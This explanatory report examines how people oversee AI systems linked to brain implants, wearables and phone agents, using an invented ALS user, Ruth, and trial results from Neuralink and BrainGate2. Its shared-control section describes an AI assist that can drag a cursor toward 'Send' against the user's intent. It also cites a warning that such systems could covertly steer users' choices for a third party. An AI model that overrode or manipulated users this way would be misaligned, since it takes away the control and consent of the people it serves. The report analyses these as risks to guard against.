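# Human Oversight of AI Systems with Access to a Person's Body, Devices and Mental States

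## What access do these AI systems have, and what does overseeing them involve?

Human oversight of an AI system is a person's ability to follow what the system does, correct it and stop it. Some AI systems read signals from the user's body or brain, act through her phone and accounts, or adjust a device that stimulates her nervous system, often all day and at home. Doctors and manufacturers may look at the records later, but the user is often the only person overseeing the system while it runs. This differs from the usual picture of an overseer outside the system, such as a doctor who reviews a computer's diagnosis or an engineer at a control panel. The user may also need the system to speak, move or stay well, so switching it off can take away those abilities or harm her health.

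"Privileged access" here means standing permission for an AI system to do any of these things. "Standing" means that she agrees once, and the system then uses the permission thousands of times without her deciding again.

### The interfaces and the people who use them

Wearable sensors are the most familiar type. An Apple Watch measures the pulse with light and records movement at the wrist, and its software uses these readings to estimate sleep, exercise and heart rhythm. Meta's Neural Band, a similar-looking wristband sold with the company's display glasses since September 2025, detects the electrical activity of muscles at the wrist so that a pinch of the fingers works as a click. Legal definitions differ on whether such signals count as neural data (measurements of nervous-system activity), because the band records the command after it has left the brain.

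Electroencephalography (EEG) headsets measure faint voltages at the scalp. One example is the Muse headband, sold by the Canadian company InteraXon, which gives wearers feedback on their brain activity while they meditate. *The Brain-Computer Interface Race Is On* (Hethcoat, 2026), a law firm's overview of the field, places consumer headsets in the middle of a spectrum and reserves the term "brain-computer interface" (BCI) for implants at the far end. This report uses the term more broadly, for any system that records brain activity and turns it into commands, text or speech, including a headset that moves a cursor.

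Recording implants pick up brain activity from inside the skull. The best-known is Neuralink's N1. A surgical robot inserts its flexible electrode threads into the brain, and software translates the activity that goes with intended movements into computer commands. Neurostimulators instead put energy into the nervous system. Hethcoat's example is Flow Neuroscience's FL-100, a prescription device for major depression that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for home use in December 2025. Other stimulators are implanted in the body, and some are closed-loop devices, which measure brain activity and adjust their own output without a human decision each time.

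The list includes assistants with permissions on a phone or computer, although they need no electrodes. They can read messages, place calls and spend money in the user's name, and engineers have begun to connect them to implants. The example used below is an agent running on Grok, the AI model made by Musk's company xAI.

The number of people with recording implants is small and rising. Neuralink counted 21 participants on 28 January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026), and Hethcoat gave the same figure in April. On 25 November the company announced that the FDA had cleared it to start LINK, a "pivotal" trial, which is a late-stage trial whose results can support an application to sell a device. The announcement, reproduced in Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*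 (2026), mentions work with "30+ participants" to date. This is the company's own rounded count of everyone it has worked with, and may differ from the number who use an implant today. The implant itself remains investigational and has not been approved, as Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

Seven of these people had their surgery in London between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. Neuralink says one of them, a medical student named Sebastian Gomez, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. Other groups have implanted devices in a few more people. In June 2026, Paradromics, a company in Texas, announced the first implantation in its speech and computer-control study (*Clinical Study*, 2026). Including those from university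 programmes, there are probably no more than a few hundred implants of this kind worldwide.

The deepest access is also the rarest, and most of what is known about living with it comes from a few dozen volunteers in trials. Neurostimulators are far more common, and surgeons have placed deep brain stimulators in well over a hundred thousand people. Manufacturers ship well over a hundred million smartwatches and fitness bands a year, though this is a rough figure from the middle of the decade, not a late-2026 count. EEG headsets and muscle-signal wristbands remain niche products by comparison.

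### From a brain signal to an action

Casey Harrell's use of a brain implant is unusually well documented. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control voluntary movement, and is a volunteer in BrainGate2, an American research trial. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024) describes how surgeons placed 256 electrodes in his left precentral gyrus, a strip of the brain that controls movement. When he tries to speak, a decoder (the model that translates recorded signals into an estimate of what a person intends, says or feels) converts the brain activity into words on a screen. Text-to-speech software then reads the words aloud in a voice that resembles the one he had before the illness.

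He writes in Springer Nature Research Communities' *Living life through a brain-computer interface* that speech was "only half of the puzzle" in regaining his independence, because he also needed a computer mouse to work. The speech decoder now acts as his keyboard and a second decoder, for the cursor, as his mouse. With both, he ran his own computer and held a full-time job. Card, Singer-Clark, Peracha and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, report more than 3,800 hours of use at home over nearly two years, with no researcher present.

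Harrell does the clicking himself, but Neuralink has tried handing that part to an AI agent in a test with one man, with its engineers present. In October 2026 the engineers spent 72 hours at the home of the man, who had lost his speech and joined VOICE, the company's speech trial. They built eight prototype functions there, which Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* lists from the company's blog. With one of them, he thinks the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and a Grok agent carries it out on his computer by itself. Another feeds his synthetic voice into an iPhone call, and he used it to ring his wife. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that Neuralink has published no figures on how accurately the system recognises commands or how reliably the Grok and phone links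 work.

Ruth, an invented user with ALS, illustrates what such a combination would mean in daily life. She can no longer speak intelligibly or use her hands, but she can still move her eyes. An implant picks up her speech when she tries to say words aloud, not when she says them silently in her head, and an app on her phone turns it into text and a voice. An assistant on the same phone has permission to use her messages, calls and accounts. Her sister lives with her and sets up the equipment each morning. Ruth's setup combines Harrell's decoder and home use with the VOICE participant's agent and phone link, and she assumes that all of it works on an ordinary day.

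Suppose she wants the pharmacy to deliver her prescription on Friday.

1. Ruth tries to say the request. Electrodes record the activity, and the implant sends it wirelessly to an external device. Data have now left her body.
2. Software detects that she is trying to speak, and the decoder produces text. The device may keep the text and the recording, and the manufacturer may collect recordings to improve its decoders.
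3. The text goes to the assistant. Large models mostly run on their provider's servers, so the request will usually leave the house, and a second company then holds it for some time.
4. The assistant looks up the prescription and places the order. To do this it reads material that never passed through the implant, such as old messages, her address and her payment details.
5. The pharmacy receives the order and has no means of telling whether Ruth dictated it or the assistant composed it.

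Neuralink's engineers tested an optional greeting for phone calls that lets the other person know the caller uses a communication aid. The greeting helps a little with the last step, but it doesn't indicate who chose the words.

The amount of data stored in step 2 is already large. Neuralink's participants have streamed more than 50,000 hours of neural data since the trials began, over 9,000 of them from the first participant, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. The company used the recordings to train a brain foundation model, a general model that engineers can adapt to many tasks. In return, some users' calibration time fell from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week, according to a company post that ETV Bharat (2026) quotes in a Kannada-language news report. The company also plans, according to the same post, to pool data across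 participants and to offer outside programmers "an API for the motor cortex", a standard connection through which other software could use the signals.

A decoder trained on one person's brain recordings can be useful to another person. In one experiment, Neuralink moved a model from a participant labelled P9 to another, P2, and left 99% of its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) unchanged. The model outperformed the decoder P2 was using. A rule that applies only to raw recordings would not cover this kind of transfer.

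### Five kinds of access

Ruth's request to the pharmacy took a few seconds and used several permissions. They are worth considering separately, because a person may reasonably want to grant some and refuse others.

| Kind of access | What the system may do | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Record signals from the body or brain | The implant records activity from the speech area of her motor cortex |
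| Inferring | Estimate what she intends, says or feels | The decoder estimates the words she is trying to say |
| Storing or sharing | Keep signals, text or conclusions, or pass them on | The manufacturer keeps recordings, and the assistant's provider receives her requests |
| Acting on devices | Send, call, buy, delete or change settings | The assistant orders the prescription |
| Altering the body or brain | Deliver stimulation or a drug | None, since her implant only records |

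Other interfaces combine these differently. A smartwatch senses bodily signals, makes inferences from them and stores data. A simple stimulator alters brain activity and may record nothing. An assistant on an ordinary phone can take actions, store data and infer a good deal about its user from text, without any bodily signal.

Some of the bundling is unavoidable. A decoder needs recorded signals to estimate words, and an assistant needs an estimate of the words to follow a spoken command. Storing the recordings is less clearly necessary. A device could in principle decode each sentence and then discard the recording, although the user might then lose the steadier decoding that long recordings make possible. The assistant does not need access to a bank account to help the user speak.

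Neuralink acknowledges that the speech signal varies with fatigue, attention and the way a participant imagines speaking. Engineers treat this variation as a problem to correct, but it also means that a recording made to recover words carries traces of how tired or attentive the participant was, and someone could look for them. Permission to record for speech therefore doesn't cover everything a company might later infer from the recording, and the participant would have to decide separately what to allow.

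Small design changes can widen a system's access without any new consent form. Until the October prototypes, the VOICE participant pressed a button to start and stop decoding. The new software instead detects his intention to speak. This helps people with ALS, who gradually lose the ability to press a button. But to detect the start of an utterance, the software must analyse the signal before the utterance begins, and it now judges when to decode, which the participant used to control with the button.

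### Four powers of oversight

For the user, oversight means being able to know what the system does, set limits on it, stop it, and permanently withdraw from it.

Ruth needs to be able to find out what the system records and infers, where the data go, and what the assistant has done in her name. Current products provide some of this information. The VOICE participant could see the strength and spread of his neural signals in real time, and he used the display to find ways of imagining speech that gave a stronger signal. The display helped him operate the system, but to oversee it he would also want a list of the agent's actions and of the places where his recordings ended up, which a picture of brain activity doesn't show.

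Setting limits means deciding in advance what the assistant may do. Ruth might let it order medicine but not write to her employer, or let it record only when she is in conversation. Limits also make a system harder to use. One of the October prototypes lets the participant start speaking from a locked phone, because unlocking it and opening an app is slow for someone who cannot use his hands. Most people would accept the weaker security for speech, but they might hesitate if the same shortcut also gave access to the agent.

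Stopping is the power to interrupt what a system is doing now, and its value depends on what the system does afterward. Engineers use the term "safe state" for the condition a device falls back to when it stops or fails. Being off is safe enough for a lamp, but if Ruth's only switch turns off both the assistant and her voice, she can't explain why she used it. She needs to be able to stop the assistant and keep talking.

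Permanent withdrawal ends the permission itself. It covers the data that companies already hold and perhaps, as the transfer from P9 to P2 suggests, the models they have trained on it. A wristband user completes the physical part of withdrawal by taking the device off. An implant stays in the skull until a surgeon removes it, so a person who has stopped using one still has to decide whether to have a second operation.

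The user rarely holds these powers alone. Harrell's system worked at home because care partners, after some training, could run it without researchers (Nature Asia, 2026). The registry entry for *VOICE* lists "presence of a stable caregiver" among the conditions for joining. Ruth's sister can therefore stop the system when Ruth cannot, but she can also leave it on or off against Ruth's wishes.

### When the system carries the objection

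If the assistant does something Ruth does not want, her quickest way to object is to try to say so, and that attempt passes through the implant, the decoder and the phone that runs the assistant. She therefore relies on the system she is overseeing to carry her instructions. Someone who dislikes what her smartwatch is doing, by contrast, can complain about it or take it off without the watch's help.

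No malice is needed for this to go wrong. The link may be down. The decoder may get the words wrong: Harrell marked 92% of his 183,060 sentences as at least mostly correct, an impressive result for a man with his degree of paralysis, and it leaves more than 14,000 sentences that he did not mark that way. Or the decoder may get every word right and the software may put them in the wrong place. If Ruth is dictating a message and tries to say "stop, don't send that", the phone could simply add those words to the message. An assistant that finishes or rephrases her sentences adds one more point at which a refusal might come out as something milder. (These last two cases are hypothetical. Nobody has reported them from the trials.)

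Disabled people have always depended on others to pass on their complaints, sometimes complaints about those same people. A carer who reads a letter board for someone can misread it, by accident or on purpose. The implant may well be an improvement, since it gives Ruth a way to complain about her carer. But nobody in the room can check its decoder by looking at it, the way visitors can watch a carer with a letter board and check the spelling. The decoder also shares a phone with an assistant that can send messages in Ruth's name.

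It matters, then, whether Ruth can object without going through the system. The most obvious way is with her eyes. Bradford Smith, Neuralink's first participant with ALS, communicated by eye tracking before his implant, but the tracker failed in bright light. He said in ALS News Today's *1st ALS patient to get Neuralink brain implant finds new voice* that it kept him "stuck in a dark room". An eye tracker would still give Ruth a second route in dim light at home. An agreed eye signal to her sister would work in any light, but only when her sister is there. A physical stop button is worth keeping alongside the automatic speech detection for as long as Ruth can press it. ALS tends to remove these options over the same years in which she comes to rely more on the implant.

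## What can they infer about a person's thoughts and feelings?

Ruth would want to know whether her speech decoder can also pick up words she only thinks, and whether the same recordings show how she feels. The answers depend on what the electrodes measure and how much the software adds, because a decoder can produce fluent sentences from weak evidence.

### From electrical activity to words

*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa et al., 2025) uses a decoder typical of implanted systems that produce text. Each electrode measures the voltage in the surrounding tissue 30,000 times a second. Every 10 or 20 milliseconds, software reduces these measurements to two numbers per electrode. One is how often the voltage crossed a threshold, which is a rough count of nearby neurons firing. The other is the signal's power. These numbers go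 into a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. Every 80 milliseconds, the network outputs a probability for silence and for each of 39 phonemes, the basic sounds of English.

Training the network is awkward, because Ruth makes no intelligible sound and nobody can mark the moment at which she attempted the "f" of "Friday". The researchers know only which sentence she was trying to say. They use a method called connectionist temporal classification, which adds up the probabilities of all the timings that would spell out that sentence and adjusts the network to raise the total:

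loss = −log Σ p(π | x)

Here x is the recording, and the sum runs over every timing π that fits the sentence. The method doesn't need exact timings, but it still needs a person to attempt known sentences on request.

A language model then turns the phoneme probabilities into words. It has learned from a large body of text which words tend to follow which, and it searches for the sentence that best fits both the phonemes and ordinary English. In simplified form:

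P(words | signal) ∝ P(signal | words) × P(words)

P(signal | words) reflects Ruth's brain activity. P(words) comes from other people's writing and would be the same if she had no implant.

Suppose she wants to write to her cousin Dina. Speakers make "d" and "t" with the tongue in the same place, so a decoder can easily confuse them. Say the neural evidence favours "Dina" by 3 to 1, while the language model favours "Tina", the commoner name, by 10 to 1. Multiplied together, the odds are 10 to 3 for "Tina". The brain signal pointed to the right name and the message goes to the wrong person. (The odds are made up, but the arithmetic is how such systems combine evidence.)

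Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review written largely by staff of the company Tether Evo, that language models bias output towards common phrases. They say this puts text such as passwords, jokes, poetry and unusual names at risk. They worry more about a plausible wrong word than a garbled one, because a reader can often work out what a garbled word was meant to be.

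Ruth would still want to keep the language model on, because it can reduce errors. In one system covered by the review, using the model to rescore candidate sentences cut the word error rate from 25.6% to 19.4%. This rate, the usual measure of accuracy, counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the intended sentence. But a finished sentence looks equally fluent whether the brain signal or the language model determined its wording. The review recommends that interfaces show how confident the system is and let the user limit how much the system completes for her.

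### Silent speech in the motor cortex

Kunz and colleagues worked with four volunteers in the BrainGate2 trial, labeled T12, T15, T16 and T17. Three have ALS, and T16 had a stroke in the brain stem. T15 is Casey Harrell. T17 can move only his eyes. All four have microelectrode arrays in the motor cortex to pick up attempted speech, and the researchers wanted to know what else the arrays could detect.

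Participants tried to say seven short words, mouthed them, imagined them in three different ways, heard them and read them silently. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. For participant T12, a simple classifier identified 97.9% of the words she tried to say and 72.6% of those she imagined saying. For T16, it did better on words she heard (92.1%) than on words she tried to say (80.0%). The test used only seven words in a laboratory, which is much simpler than conversation, but the result means that signals from an implant placed for speech can carry traces of what other people say to its user, which few people would expect from a consent form about speech.

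Imagined words produced much the same pattern of activity as attempted ones, only weaker. The strength of the activity may vary with the thought. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, asked eight people in a brain scanner to imagine repeating syllables softly or loudly, and found more activity in speech motor areas when the imagined voice was louder. If the same holds for implants, an emphatic thought would be easier to pick up than a passing one, though a scan of eight people is weak evidence.

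The team then decoded whole imagined sentences in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rate was 14% for T15, 24% for T12 and 33% for T16. Only T15 and T16 tried the 125,000-word vocabulary, and their error rates ran from 26% to 54%, in sessions of 15 to 29 test sentences. The often-quoted "74% accuracy" corresponds to the 26% error rate, the best result with the larger vocabulary. The participants also cooperated fully. They imagined sentences shown on a screen, using whichever technique suited them, and T15 ended up imagining the words in the voice of a well-known actor.

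Private thought is harder to test because nobody can check what the person was thinking. The researchers therefore gave people tasks in which they would probably talk to themselves without being told to. T12 memorised a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. Before she moved, the speech area of her motor cortex already carried information about each arrow. The effect disappeared when she had only one arrow to remember, or a shape that was easier to picture than to name. The effect was weaker in T16.

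In another task, T15 and T16 silently counted one kind of shape in a grid of 100 shapes, where the correct total was between 10 and 20. The decoded numbers rose as the count went on. People usually cite this result as a leak of private thought, and it is one, but the researchers had paired the decoder with a language model that could output only number words. With the ordinary 125,000-word model, an average trial yielded 0.45 number words for T15 and 2.0 for T16. Someone reading that output might have learned that they were counting, but not the total.

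The team also prompted T15 and T16 to think of things such as a favourite film quotation, and at other times to clear their minds. Verbal prompts produced an average of 22.3 decoded words for T15 and 9.3 for T16. Most of the output was gibberish. The team did not publish it, partly for privacy and partly because they couldn't tell whether it matched what the participants had been thinking.

The "clear your mind" trials still produced 5.8 words for T15 and 4.6 for T16. Perhaps neither participant managed to stop thinking in words, or perhaps the system makes words out of background activity. We can't tell which from the output alone, and that should worry anyone who wants to use decoded text as evidence of what a person thought.

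Kunz and colleagues' brain device decoded sentences that people had agreed to imagine. Nobody has yet decoded complete, intelligible sentences from free thinking, so Scientific American's headline about the device, *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech*, is easy to misread. Other groups had also decoded inner speech before, as Kunz and colleagues acknowledge.

### Keeping silent speech out of the output

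A decoder trained only on attempted speech still decoded imagined sentences better than chance. This is directly relevant to Ruth, whose implant is supposed to respond only when she tries to speak.

Fortunately the two kinds of speech do differ. When the researchers mixed attempted and imagined words within a session, the average activity shifted in a consistent direction whenever a participant was really trying to speak. They call this direction the motor-intent dimension and define it as:

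v = (c_attempted − c_inner) / ‖c_attempted − c_inner‖

Each c is the average activity across all seven words. When the researchers removed the part of the signal along v, they could still identify the word about as well as before, but found it much harder to tell whether the person had tried to say it or only imagined it. The dimension was present even in T17, who makes no movement when either trying to speak or imagining it. That is encouraging for someone like Ruth, whose paralysis will progress.

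To make use of the difference, Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder on both attempted and imagined speech, labelling every imagined sentence as silence. On recorded data, it decoded attempted speech about as well as before and largely stopped responding to imagined speech. They had not yet tried it in live use. They note that an earlier decoder for attempted speech had rarely produced unintended output even without this training.

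Some people would rather communicate by imagined speech, because trying to speak is tiring. For them the decoder can't treat imagined speech as silence, so the team tried a password. T12 had to think "chittychittybangbang", a word that hardly anyone thinks by accident, before the system would print anything. It responded correctly in 79 of 80 trials (the reported 98.75%), half of which included the keyword. The test involved only one participant and a 50-word vocabulary, and after a correct unlock the system still had a word error rate of 43%. One error in 80 may also bother someone who thinks in words all day.

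The password protects only the decoder's output. The decoder has to process everything else T12 says to herself to find the keyword, so the password would not by itself stop a company from storing the signal or analysing it later. The same is presumably true of "Hey Neuralink", the phrase the VOICE participant thinks to call up his agent.

### Faster decoders, and less work for the user

Many of the later results that Khajehnejad and colleagues report concern how fast decoders work and how little data they need from a new user. One group trained a decoder on six participants together and cut the word error rate by an average of 51.1% compared with decoders trained on one person each. With fewer than 200 sentences from a new user, the rate fell below 7%. Another model, pretrained on 367 hours of recordings from humans and monkeys, reached a word error rate of 10.22%. Other systems synthesise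 a voice as the person tries to speak, without waiting for a finished sentence, and one of them has a processing delay of 10 milliseconds.

This progress is mainly in decoding speech that people intend to produce, but it reduces one practical protection, the many hours of cooperation a decoder has needed from the person it decodes. Two hundred sentences might take an hour. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), another review, expects that some adaptation to each user will remain necessary. It also recommends that decoders which keep adapting ask for the user's explicit confirmation, so that small errors don't build up and change what the user appears to say.

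Making decoded speech more expressive also involves inferring emotion. People express annoyance or doubt through pitch, rhythm and stress, but most decoders discard these and produce flat speech. Khajehnejad and colleagues want future systems to decode emotion too, and think the motor and auditory regions carry enough information in principle. Ruth might be delighted to have a voice that conveys her annoyance. But her implant would have to estimate her mood to do this, and it could make her sound angry when she isn't.

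### Plans and awareness

The motor cortex is active near the final command to move. The posterior parietal cortex, further back in the brain, is active earlier, while a person is planning. It also carries some inner speech. Wandelt and colleagues, cited by Kunz and colleagues, decoded imagined words from electrodes in the supramarginal gyrus, which is part of this region.

Nancy Smith, a paralysed woman with an implant in her posterior parietal cortex, used it to play a piano keyboard on a screen by imagining the finger movements. It seemed to her that the keys were playing themselves, *Nature* reported in November 2025. Richard Andersen, who led the trial, said the system detected her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to play.

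In 2011 Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded single neurons in epilepsy patients, who pressed a key whenever they liked and then reported when they had first felt the urge. Using about 250 neurons in the medial frontal cortex, the researchers could predict the decision with over 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before the reported moment. However, people are not very good at timing their own urges. Aaron Schurger and colleagues also argued in 2012 that the slow build-up of brain activity before a spontaneous movement may partly be random fluctuation that crosses a threshold, in which case it isn't an unconscious decision.

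Signals can precede a person's report of her intention by a fraction of a second, and researchers still disagree about what those signals represent. Detecting them falls well short of knowing her plans for next week. The fraction of a second could still matter to Ruth, because people sometimes change their minds just before they act, and a system that responds to the earliest sign of a plan leaves her less time to change hers.

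### Reading language from outside the skull

Results from scanners and headsets are easy to overrate because they all come out as text. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) notes that this text may be an exact transcription, a reconstruction of the meaning, or a choice from a list of candidates. It says each needs its own test.

In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues published an fMRI decoder that captured the gist of what a person was hearing or imagining, often in different words. Functional MRI cannot follow individual words because it tracks blood oxygen, which lags behind brain activity by seconds. Three volunteers each spent 16 hours in a scanner listening to stories. The researchers used an early GPT model to propose phrases and kept those whose predicted brain response best matched the real one.

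Tang and colleagues also tested whether the decoder would work on an unwilling person. A decoder trained on other people's brains did little better than chance, and volunteers could defeat one trained on their own by silently counting or naming animals. Tang and Alexander Huth have since reduced the training to about an hour by aligning a new person's brain responses with those of earlier volunteers, but the person must lie still in a scanner for that hour.

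Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic field and is fast enough to track speech, but it needs a shielded room. In research that Khajehnejad and colleagues summarise, a model identified which of more than 1,500 sound clips a person was hearing, with an accuracy of 41% on average and 80% at best. The model was choosing from a list, and the person was listening rather than composing sentences. Brain2Qwerty, which researchers at Meta described in 2025, decoded sentences from people's brain activity as they typed. It got 32% of the characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. Because the participants were moving their fingers, these figures don't show that it could read an unspoken sentence.

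Consumer headsets use EEG, and claims that EEG can be turned into free text are in dispute. Many of the models were given the correct preceding words during testing, a procedure known as teacher forcing, so the language model had to predict only one word at a time. In 2024, Hyejeong Jo and colleagues replaced the brain recordings with random noise and found that scores could be about as good as with EEG. In such cases, the language model produces fluent sentences using little or no information from the brain.

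A Muse headband has four main electrodes, far fewer than a laboratory cap. Such devices can estimate reasonably well whether someone is asleep and, more roughly, whether she is drowsy or relaxed. There is no good evidence that any consumer headset can decode the words a person is thinking.

### Mood and attention from bodily signals

Smartwatches turn heart rate and its variability into a "stress" score, but coffee or a flight of stairs can also raise the pulse. In a 2025 analysis, Björn Siepe, Eiko Fried and colleagues compared Garmin stress scores with the stress ratings that nearly 800 students gave several times a day over three months. They found almost no relation between the two. The watches' sleep data matched the students' own reports considerably better.

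Voice analysis does somewhat better, at least for depression. Alexa Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested software that analyses about 25 seconds of speech. It flagged 71% of the people whose questionnaires indicated moderate or severe depression, and correctly left 74% of the others unflagged. In a group of a hundred people, ten of them depressed, it would flag about seven of those ten and about 24 of the other 90. A flag might justify offering someone a proper assessment, but it would be a poor basis for deciding anything about them without asking them.

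Eye movements give some information about attention. In 2016, Robert Bixler and Sidney D'Mello reported using them to detect whether a reader's mind had wandered with about 72% accuracy, compared with about 60% for guessing. If Ruth's eye tracker stores its data, it also stores this kind of information about her attention.

Muscle signals reveal most about movement, including the small movements of silent speech. *Multi-Subject Pretraining Enables Short-Calibration Personalization for Closed-Corpus Surface EMG Speech Decoding* (2026) describes a decoder that uses signals from eight sensors on the skin. After a short calibration, it worked for 27 healthy people it had not been trained on, as long as they kept to a fixed set of 50 sentences. Accuracy fell sharply when the test sentences were not in the training data. The experiment did not cover mood.

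All these figures are averages over groups. A device with months of data on one person, including her good days, might be more accurate for her than the averages suggest. It might equally learn her habits and misclassify a change of routine as a change of mood.

### Models trained on many brains

Until recently, each of these inferences needed its own model and its own labelled data. To train a model to detect seizures, for example, developers needed neurologists to mark the seizures in hours of recordings. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) explains how brain foundation models avoid most of that work. Developers hide short stretches in a large collection of unlabelled recordings and train the model to fill in the gaps from what came before and after. After tens of thousands of these exercises, the model has learned regular patterns in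 brain activity without any labelled seizures.

Developers can then adapt the model to a particular task with few examples. According to Hanley and colleagues, one such model, BrainWave, needed five examples to detect early Alzheimer's disease and fewer than ten to distinguish children with ADHD from others. Results this good from so few examples need confirming in ordinary clinics, and Hanley and colleagues caution that real-world reliability remains to be seen. Pretraining doesn't always help. On an EEG benchmark that Yang and colleagues reproduce, some pretrained models beat EEGNet, a small conventional network, but others did much worse.

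Even so, companies are already using them. The start-up Piramidal is piloting a model with the Cleveland Clinic to assist neurologists in intensive care, and Muse has built models into its headbands to analyse sleep, among other things.

For the person who supplied the recordings, the main change is that no one has to decide in advance what they will be used for. When a laboratory collected EEG to study epilepsy, she could roughly foresee what it would find out. But someone can later adapt a model pretrained on her recordings to estimate mood or diagnose dementia, using only a handful of labelled examples, which may come from other people.

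### How much neural data add

Hanley and colleagues, including Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, argue that neural data have a stronger claim to protection than text or images, because they come from the body and because clinics and laboratories have traditionally collected them under strict rules. Foundation models break with that tradition by combining old medical archives with commercial recordings and putting both to open-ended use.

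Anna Wexler, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, objects that today's neural data reveal little that other data do not. The evidence mostly supports her on consumer devices. An advertiser who wants to know whether someone is depressed would learn more from that person's searches and messages, or from half a minute of their voice, than from a headband with four electrodes. Special rules for headbands could mislead people into thinking their phones are safer.

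Her objection is weaker for implants, because no search history contains the numbers that T16 was counting in her head. The leak was small and very few people have such implants, but for those people it exposes information that nothing else in the house records.

The objection is also about today's data, and recordings last longer than the decoders first used on them. Kunz and colleagues have put the neural data behind their findings in a public archive, as good scientific practice requires, and anyone with a better decoder can reanalyze it. Neuralink can do the same with its stored recordings. A participant who agrees to storage now is also agreeing, whether or not she realizes it, to whatever a model can extract from the recordings in ten years.

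The line between neural data and other data is less clear than either position suggests, because the decoder's guess depends on both the brain signal and what the language model predicts Ruth will say. If the language model has her old messages, it can better predict details such as the name of her cousin Dina. The decoder will then make fewer mistakes, which is what Ruth wants, but it will also get more out of signals too weak to decode by themselves, perhaps including ones she never meant to send. A law that covered only the brain recordings would leave out the messages that make them easier to decode.

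## How does a person stay in charge when the AI acts on her devices?

A wrong name on a screen does little harm until something acts on it. Once Ruth's decoder controls a cursor, a robotic arm or an assistant that has her passwords, the software has to combine the command it decoded with its own prediction of what she wants. Engineers call this shared control.

### Averaging two commands

In its simplest form, shared control is a weighted average:

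u = (1 − a)u_user + a·u_AI

Here u_user is the movement decoded from Ruth's brain, u_AI is the movement the AI would make by itself, and u is the movement the cursor or arm makes. The weight a runs from 0, where the AI contributes nothing, to 1, where her command has no effect.

Raising *a* makes the movement steadier. Decoded commands jitter, and when the AI has guessed the target correctly, the average keeps only a fraction (1 − *a*) of that jitter, or half of it at *a* = 0.5. This matters a great deal to someone who keeps overshooting a small button, and some people can't manage without help. *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 15% and 30% of BCI users never gain reliable control despite extensive training.

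The cost appears when the AI guesses wrong. Suppose Ruth has dictated an angry message and thinks better of it. "Send" is on the right of the screen and "Cancel" on the left. The AI predicts "Send", because people who write messages usually send them. If full speed to the left is −1 and full speed to the right is +1, then:

u = (1 − a)(−1) + a(+1) = 2a − 1

At a = 0.2 the cursor still goes left, at 60% of full speed. At 0.5 it doesn't move. At 0.7 it drifts right, towards "Send", even though Ruth is trying as hard as she can to move it left.

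Keeping a below one half leaves her in control only if the decoder picks up her command at full strength. If she is tired and it registers only −0.5, a has to stay below 1/3. A setting that let her overrule the AI in the morning might therefore not let her do so in the evening. A weak signal is also the usual reason for turning the assistance up, which raises a when it needs to be lower.

Averaging can also turn two sensible commands into a bad one. If Ruth steers a robotic arm around the left side of a glass and the AI steers it around the right, an equally weighted average sends the arm into the glass.

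Designers can let the weight a vary with the AI's confidence about the person's goal. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa studied this with a robot arm in 2013. Forceful help worked better than timid help when the robot had guessed the goal correctly and the task was hard, but worse when it had guessed wrong. So varying the weight helps if the AI's confidence is justified, but it gives an overconfident AI too much control.

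Other systems wait for a particular brain signal and then carry out a whole pre-specified action rather than averaging, so a jumps from 0 to 1. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that this much autonomy can outperform direct control by brain signals, but that users preferred to have more control. Not knowing what they will want in ten seconds is a good reason for that preference, and one that task scores don't measure. Ruth's assistant belongs to this group. Once she has asked for her prescription, a is effectively 1 until the assistant finishes or someone stops it.

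Ruth would also have trouble telling which part of a movement was hers. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) point out that users cannot observe how a system interprets their neural signals, and warn that it could steer their choices within milliseconds, before they notice, for a third party's benefit. Nobody has reported a case, but a slight pull towards one shop's button would be enough, and it would feel like ordinary assistance. One simple precaution is to store u_user and u_AI separately. Someone could then set a to 0 and replay a movement to see where Ruth's own command would have taken the cursor.

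### The UCLA copilot

The clearest recent test of AI assistance for brain-computer interfaces is a study by Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes the experiment. Three people without motor impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down wore EEG caps, and a decoder turned their brain signals into movements. An AI "copilot" used a camera to follow those movements, inferred the participant's goal without eye tracking, and helped the participant reach it.

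In the first task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the second, they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to designated places on a table. All four participants were significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed man finished the block task in about six and a half minutes with the copilot but could not finish the task without it.

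With the copilot, he hit targets with the cursor at 3.9 times his unaided rate. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* applies the "almost four times" figure to the robotic arm as well, but Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) correctly applies it only to the cursor. The arm task has no such ratio because he couldn't complete it unaided.

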